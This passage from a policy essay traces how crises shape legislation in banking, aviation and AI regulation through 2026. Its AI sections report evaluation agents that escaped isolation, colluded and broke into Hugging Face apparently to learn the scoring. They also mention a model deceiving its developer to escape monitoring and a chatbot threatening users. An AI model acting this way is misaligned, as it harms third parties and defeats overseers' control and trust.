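| Crisis years | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Other years | 12 | 51 | 63 |
| Total | 22 | 62 | 84 |

Congress passed an important banking law in 48 per cent of crisis years and 19 per cent of other years. A law was about two and a half times as likely in a crisis year, but more than half of the years with a law were not crisis years. The sample covers only three crises, and Romano classified laws by date alone, so she may have counted as crisis responses some laws that Congress would have passed anyway.

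In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) ranked laws by how often other legal texts cite them. They found that crises explain securities laws well but banking laws much less, and they advise reformers not to wait for a crisis before trying to change banking law. The securities result fits Stuart Banner's finding that stock market rules follow crashes. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects both the theory that Congress legislates only in a panic and the theory that special interests design the laws.

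Romano also found that laws passed in or soon after a crisis used restrictive words such as "shall" and "prohibited" an average of 1,220 times, against 339 for the others. They also had almost three times as many conditional words, such as "unless", which she treats as a sign of complexity. She also considered whether Congress compensates for its ignorance by leaving more decisions to agencies, but found no clear difference between the two groups of laws. This is good evidence that crisis laws are longer and stricter, but not that they are worse. Romano accepts that tighter or more complex rules may be justified.

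Romano's count of banking regulations rises almost without interruption from 1915 to 2015, apart from a dip in the late 1990s that agencies reversed within three years. She takes this as evidence against Coffee's curve. But the count doesn't show whether regulators enforce the rules, and a decline in enforcement is a large part of what Coffee predicts. In February 2025, for example, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to stop most of their work, and in July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. Both actions left most of the bureau's rules unchanged. Romano's data also end before the 2018 rollback, and they leave out Sarbanes-Oxley because it covers all listed companies, not only banks.

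Coffee's theory has exceptions too. Ziegler and Woolley (2015), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small groups of reformers joined with others in a "stability alliance", which made the industry less dominant in writing the rules on derivatives and systemic risk than it had been after earlier reforms. The clearing requirement survives. Large banks may also come to favor rules that keep out competitors, and Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, called regulation "a bit of a moat around our business".

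Romano is right that Congress designed Dodd-Frank without waiting for evidence. In 2009 it appointed a commission to find the causes of the financial crisis, then passed the law six months before the commission reported. She is also right that Congress used old ideas. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, and Born had raised the oversight of derivatives in 1998. But these ideas were old because the industry had blocked or ignored them, and Born's looked much better after AIG's collapse than when she first raised it.

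Expiry dates would probably have made Dodd-Frank weaker. If its rules had needed renewal after eight years, the same Congress that loosened them in 2018 would have made the decision, and the banks would have needed only to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. Congress did put an expiry date on another crisis law, the 2002 act that created government backing for terrorism insurance, and had renewed it four times by 2019, with insurers and property companies lobbying for it. Investors have no comparable lobby to argue for capital requirements. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would keep the most useful part of Romano's proposal.

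### Airport security after 11 September 2001

Aviation laws offer another test, because investigators can usually establish the cause of a crash far more clearly than anyone can establish that of a recession. On 19 November 2001, sixty-nine days after terrorists used four hijacked airliners to kill almost 3,000 people, President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act. It created the Transportation Security Administration and replaced the airlines' poorly paid contractors with federal screeners. It also required stronger cockpit doors, more armed marshals on flights and, by the end of 2002, explosives screening for all checked bags.

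For years before the September 11 attacks, government auditors reported that airport screeners missed weapons in tests and that many airports replaced their entire screening staff within a year. In 1997, a presidential commission recommended certifying the screening companies, but the FAA still had not finished the rule by the time of the attacks.

The measures differed greatly in value. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated in 2008 that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. These figures depend on guesses about how many attacks each measure would prevent, but only very different guesses would close the gap. Nobody in Congress seems to have considered that bag screening could cause road deaths by leading people to drive instead of fly. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali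 and Daniel Simon estimated that it reduced air travel by about 6 per cent and led to more than a hundred extra road deaths in late 2002.

In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall, and investigators also raised concerns about tired crews. In 2010 Congress told the FAA to write new rules on fatigue. It also raised the experience required of most new co-pilots from 250 hours of flying to 1,500, although both pilots in the crash already had more than 2,000.

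### The 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Congress encouraged more of this in a law that President Donald Trump signed on 5 October 2018. Twenty-four days later, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

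After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond and left the plane in service. Its analysts estimated that without a repair, the flaw might cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so. It already had the authority to ground the plane in November, but used it only after the second crash.

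The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act followed in December 2020, twenty-one months after the second crash. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like the one on the MAX, gave the FAA the power to approve the individual engineers who acted on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to pressure those engineers. Congress had several long investigations to draw on, and these provisions closely fit the causes of the crashes, so the act is a counterexample to Romano's claim that crisis laws tend to fit badly.

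The 2020 act has a mixed record. It required modern cockpit alerts on any new airliner certified after December 2022, but when two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The act dealt mainly with design, and this was a manufacturing error. The FAA then limited Boeing's production, but in 2025 it relaxed the limit and again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates itself.

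### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Aircraft near busy airports already had to carry ADS-B Out, a system that broadcasts their position. The Army was exempt for sensitive missions, and the helicopter was not transmitting, though it was on a training flight. Neither aircraft had to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft nearby. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

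Senator Maria Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee's press office that the NTSB had been recommending ADS-B In for 20 years. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require it by the end of 2031. The Pentagon objected shortly before the House vote in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers, air collision victim families urge US House to pass aviation safety* (2026), and the bill failed. CBS News reported that its defeat angered the victims' families.

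In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. Early drafts had left the details of the equipment to the FAA, but the version that passed required ADS-B In on almost all aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out, with the same 2031 deadline, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026). The two chambers then negotiated until 7 December 2026, when committee leaders announced a deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes a bill that requires ADS-B In, orders safety reviews of helicopter routes nationwide and ends the military's exemption for routine and training flights. Neither chamber had voted on the bill, which the leaders planned to attach to a year-end package.

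The one benefit of the delay was that the House wrote its bill after the NTSB's final report and tried to address all 50 of the board's recommendations, whereas the Senate had voted before the investigation was finished. But if Congress passes the compromise, airlines may have until almost seven years after the collision to install a device that investigators had wanted long before it. One well-placed opponent could hold up the bill for months, even though 67 people had died within sight of the Capitol, the Senate was unanimous and families kept returning to lobby.

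### Learning from near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA set up a system for reporting such incidents in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then send out alerts about hazards. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports the incident within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Crimes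 and accidents are excluded. People have filed more than two million reports.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began work in the late 1990s, after two crashes in 1996 had killed 340 people. A presidential commission had called for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA sat on the team. They studied past accidents, and later incident data, to find recurring failures. They estimated how many of those accidents each possible remedy would have prevented and what it would cost. Members then adopted the best remedies voluntarily and tracked one another's progress. The FAA made some remedies compulsory, including cockpit warnings of high ground ahead.

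By the team's measure, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. After the Colgan crash in 2009, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person until the collision over Washington almost sixteen years later. The team can't claim all the credit, because newer planes were safer and accident rates had been falling for decades, and it had no comparison group to isolate its effect. Even so, no crisis law in finance has a comparable record.

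Both programmes depended on unusual conditions. Pilots have an obvious reason to report hazards, since they are on the plane. Airlines fly similar aircraft, so they can all learn from one airline's narrow escape, and passengers who read about a crash may avoid flying altogether. The FAA could impose a remedy if companies refused it. Both programmes also began after people had died, so they show that an industry with such a system can learn a great deal without another disaster, but not that it will build the system without a first one.

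Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. After the Lion Air crash, and months before the second 737 MAX crash, several American pilots used NASA's system to complain about the aircraft. One called its flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". At Reagan National, the NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were much closer. The FAA had the data and the power to move the helicopter route, but it did not permanently close the route until March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

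## AI rules before any large AI accident, 2019 to 2025

By the end of 2025 the European Union, China, California and New York had all adopted binding rules for advanced AI, although no AI accident had killed a large number of people or disabled a power grid. These laws disprove the strict form of the claim that governments will not regulate AI until it causes a catastrophe. But politicians dropped or postponed many of the provisions that would have cost Western companies the most, and laws about harms with identifiable victims passed more easily.

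### Europe's AI Act

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission took longer and published its proposal in April 2021. It wanted to protect people's rights and to stop the 27 member states from each writing their own rules.

The closest thing to a disaster behind the EU's proposed AI Act was a Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Campaigners often cited the scandal during the negotiations, but von der Leyen had promised AI legislation eighteen months before the resignation.

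The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as marking exams or sorting job applications. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate or program on request.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments adopted a joint position that included provisions on general-purpose AI, which they had begun drafting before the release. The subject was therefore already on the agenda, but ChatGPT made it much harder for lawmakers to leave it vague. The European Parliament wrote stricter provisions in 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding ones the following month. The Act became law in 2024.

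Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

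As of December 2026, only part of the Act applies. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the standards that companies were supposed to follow are not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

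The EU responded by postponing the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, late standards and slow national governments had made the burden "heavier than expected". "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," said Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The changes did not satisfy critics who want lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they left in place what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

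Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned companies from selling AI systems in the EU that can make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children, unless adequate safeguards prevent it. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Parliament and national governments added it after users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made such images in large numbers around the start of 2026. The EU thus acted on a harm that people were already suffering, even as it delayed rules against mostly anticipated harms.

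### What American officials were watching

Before ChatGPT, the US government's AI plans rarely mentioned people harmed by AI. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed the events discussed in 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96 per cent of the references were to what he calls traditional matters, such as technical advances, military rivals and computers beating people at games. Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, even though the press had covered wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes.

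Schiff defined focusing events much more broadly than Birkland, whose definition would exclude a computer's victory at a board game. He coded the documents alone, and nearly all of them came from the executive branch, whose officials may avoid writing about scandals. The results therefore describe what agencies thought worth citing, and members of Congress may have had other concerns.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress to test which group's attention shifted first. Members of Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or about its economic promise, but not when the public tweeted more about ethics.

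Members did raise ethics in 28 per cent of their AI tweets, by Schiff's counts, against 5 per cent of the public's. Their interest seems to have come from somewhere else. The sample is small, at little more than one tweet a day from all of Congress, and Schiff warns that his method can't firmly establish cause and effect. Still, both studies suggest that an impressive new AI system would get Washington's attention more easily than reports of harm.

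### ChatGPT as a policy window

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, treats ChatGPT's release as a policy window in Kingdon's sense and a kind of early warning shot. The release also partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and unusual, and officials could try the chatbot on the same day as everyone else. But nobody had died, and no town or group of workers had suffered a loss that would lead them to organise.

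In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told companies to notify the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and to share the results of safety tests. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also founded safety institutes to test new models, but companies could decide whether to cooperate.

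China adopted binding rules on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. The search company Baidu released a chatbot in March 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures in April. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final version in July. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must use lawful training data and keep output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also submit a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

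These measures extended a system of information control much older than ChatGPT. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and, days before ChatGPT came out, had adopted rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The regulator could adapt these rules without a vote in a legislature.

### Why the American response did not last

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require regular reports but had not finalized it. Later that year, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

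The US response was so fragile partly because Congress had no suitable bill close to passage when ChatGPT appeared. The EU's bill was already nineteen months old, so negotiators could add a chapter to it. American senators spent late 2023 learning about AI in private forums and published a list of priorities in May 2024. In the meantime, Biden issued an executive order, which a later president could cancel by signing another. The order also had few defenders outside the field, because no group of victims relied on it for protection.

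The lack of a party divide over AI also helped. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied the debates behind four AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad agreement between the parties, even on some fairly strict rules. AI was so new that neither party had a settled position on it. Sponsors could bring in academics whom both sides trusted, and could attach a bill to a subject that the parties weren't already fighting over. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

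In their account, the agreement weakened after 2022 as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, companies coordinated their lobbying more, and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it. The survey evidence is limited, since only about 2 per cent of the legislators they emailed took part. They also chose their four cases from laws that had passed, so the cases can't show how often similar bills failed. But the timing they describe was unlucky for people who wanted federal rules, because ChatGPT drew attention to AI just as the early agreement about it was fading.

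### California's veto and the dispute over evidence

With Congress inactive, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

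Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He added that in the previous month he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks". OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, so his stated reasons may not have been the only ones.

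*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the veto as an example of how demanding proof can prevent anyone from obtaining it. AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A record of safety can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

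Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, since they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen such measures. By its count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine fully and five in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

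People who would rather wait to regulate AI have serious arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to learn what risks AI adds to those of ordinary software before they write new laws. The EU's AI Act partly supports both positions. Its first draft overlooked the kind of model that became most important, and the EU then set deadlines for standards that nobody had written.

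Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. The comparison shows that companies can demand evidence in order to stall, but it relies on cases where the danger turned out to be real. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, came to look much safer while Congress was still considering bills to regulate it.

Process rules are less risky in such cases, because a reporting duty does little damage if the danger turns out to be small. Casper and colleagues call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible", which probably understates it, and reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2024 seventeen researchers published a proposal for evidence-based AI policy that asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" measures, and they also favoured incident reporting.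 Casper and colleagues criticise the proposal for being vague and for not disclosing that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, later helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto.

### What California and New York passed

That group's report led to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the reasons for the law, which include the group's report, advances in what AI models can do and gaps in what companies disclose, but no particular accident.

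SB 53 mostly sets procedures for AI developers to follow. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish basic information about it. If the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer mostly decides what the plan says, but the state can fine it for not following the plan. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

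Its definition of a reportable incident leaves out most near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt. The main near miss it does cover is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. NASA's reporting system for pilots, by contrast, is useful mainly because it collects incidents in which nobody was hurt.

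New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 and cut the fines by 90%. The signed law, which takes effect in January 2027, still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

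| Law | What opened the way | Incident reports | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A political promise in 2019; ChatGPT strengthened the rules for general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay for the largest models | AI Office can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals | Illegal output | Internet regulator and other agencies can suspend a service |
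| California's SB 53, 2025 | The veto of SB 1047 and an expert report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | California's example | Within 72 hours | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developers that SB 53's main duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that.

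### Teenagers' deaths and deepfakes

Harm with identifiable victims led to some laws, on a small scale. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

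California's legislature was already considering SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, when the Raines sued, and Garcia had campaigned for the bill. Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they made such referrals. People injured by a violation can sue.

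On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it could amount to a total ban for minors. The deaths helped pass the law requiring safeguards, but they were not enough to get the stronger bill enacted.

Deepfake abuse led to a federal law. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them online. Her family spent months trying to get them removed. In January 2024 millions of people saw fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act that June. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, nineteen months after the pictures of Berry appeared.

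The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. The act places no duties on the companies that build image generators.

The two suicides fit Birkland's criteria better than the deepfakes do. Each death was sudden, and the public and legislators learned of it at the same time, when the family sued months later. The lawsuits also blamed specific companies, as Pecora's hearings did after the crash of 1929. Deepfake abuse was common and scattered across the country, and it had gone on for years. In 2019, Virginia made it a crime to share such images.

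Yet by the end of 2025 Congress had passed a law on deepfakes but not on companion chatbots. The cost to industry probably explains much of the difference. Congress could punish people who post fake images, and require websites to remove them, without restricting any AI developer. Meta, TikTok and other large platforms endorsed the act. Protecting teenagers from chatbots would require companies to redesign a product they want people to keep using.

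## The AI incidents of 2026 and what lawmakers did

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In September, the Australian government learned that such an agent had breached a health data portal in June. Neither break-in is known to have injured anybody. The break-ins and two alarming discoveries about what AI could do test how governments respond to AI incidents far short of a catastrophe. By early December, members of Congress had proposed licensing AI models, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and limiting how fast models improve, but Congress had passed none of these proposals.

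### The White House changed course before the break-ins

At the start of 2026, the federal government was doing more to block AI regulation than to write it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government as opposing state efforts to regulate frontier AI for fear of slowing the technology's development.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in American AI policy from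 the Mythos announcement. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

By early June, President Trump had issued an executive order on voluntary government reviews of new models, and Congress had a detailed draft law, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report accidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap fines at $1 million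 to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called this a "non-starter". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A similar dispute over state laws had held up oil spill legislation for about fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

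Meanwhile, the White House had begun to influence which models the public could use. In June the government limited access to Anthropic's models. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalised the practice of government approval for new models. Third Way's *Check before launch* calls the arrangement "ad hoc governance" through executive orders and export control directives. It adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, has a budget of only $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

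Before anyone had heard of the July break-in, the administration had already gone from resisting AI rules to delaying a model's release. A demonstration of what AI could do seems to have been enough to change its position. This fits Daniel Schiff's earlier finding that federal documents on AI cited technical advances far more often than scandals or accidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.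 OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Members of Congress introduced two AI bills on 23 July. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack.

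California's vetoed SB 1047 had already included a kill switch in 2024. A kill switch would have been an imperfect response to the July break-in because OpenAI was running the agents on its own evaluation, and an official order to stop them would have helped only after somebody in government knew what the agents were doing. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed new rules on keeping models contained, which addressed the problem more directly (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

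The FRONTIER Act was the other bill introduced on 23 July. Obernolte and Trahan had taken its core from their June draft, so the break-in can't have inspired it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. The break-in might have hurried the last few days.

Still, the FRONTIER Act would have covered incidents like the Hugging Face break-in better than existing state law does. California's SB 53 leaves out most near misses, so it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, which began in a test and injured nobody. A summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without requiring any injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm.

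### A researcher resigns

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public with their fears. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were soon negotiating a safety bill. As majority leader, Thune has great influence over which bills the Senate votes on. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

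Those people were anonymous and might have been promoting the bill. They called it the only realistic chance of a law before the midterm elections and expected the senators to introduce it as early as the following week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious frontier AI bills in December, and this bill was not among them.

If the account is right, Coxon's resignation brought the Senate's Republican leader into negotiations, which the break-in had not done in seven weeks. The resignation was more like Paul Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, in which experts warned about their own field. It wasn't a focusing event, because it harmed nobody.

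In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement that calls for the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors.

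The break-in probably made these warnings easier to believe, and politicians tended to cite both. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) began with the warnings from experts and executives, then mentioned developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter urging the Senate to set binding standards.

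Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, relied more directly on the incidents. They wrote to congressional leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wanted a vote on a bill they had unveiled in autumn 2025. It would require the most powerful models to undergo government testing before release, under a programme in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Kingdon's theory would predict this, since the incidents gave two policy entrepreneurs a new argument for a proposal they already had.

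Hawley also planned a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and gave the company until 1 October to answer sixteen questions.

### Why September produced no law

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. President Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". In the Senate, Hawley's proposal, a kill switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy and a plan by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence were competing for attention. Senators interviewed for *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026)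 said that none of them was likely to advance.

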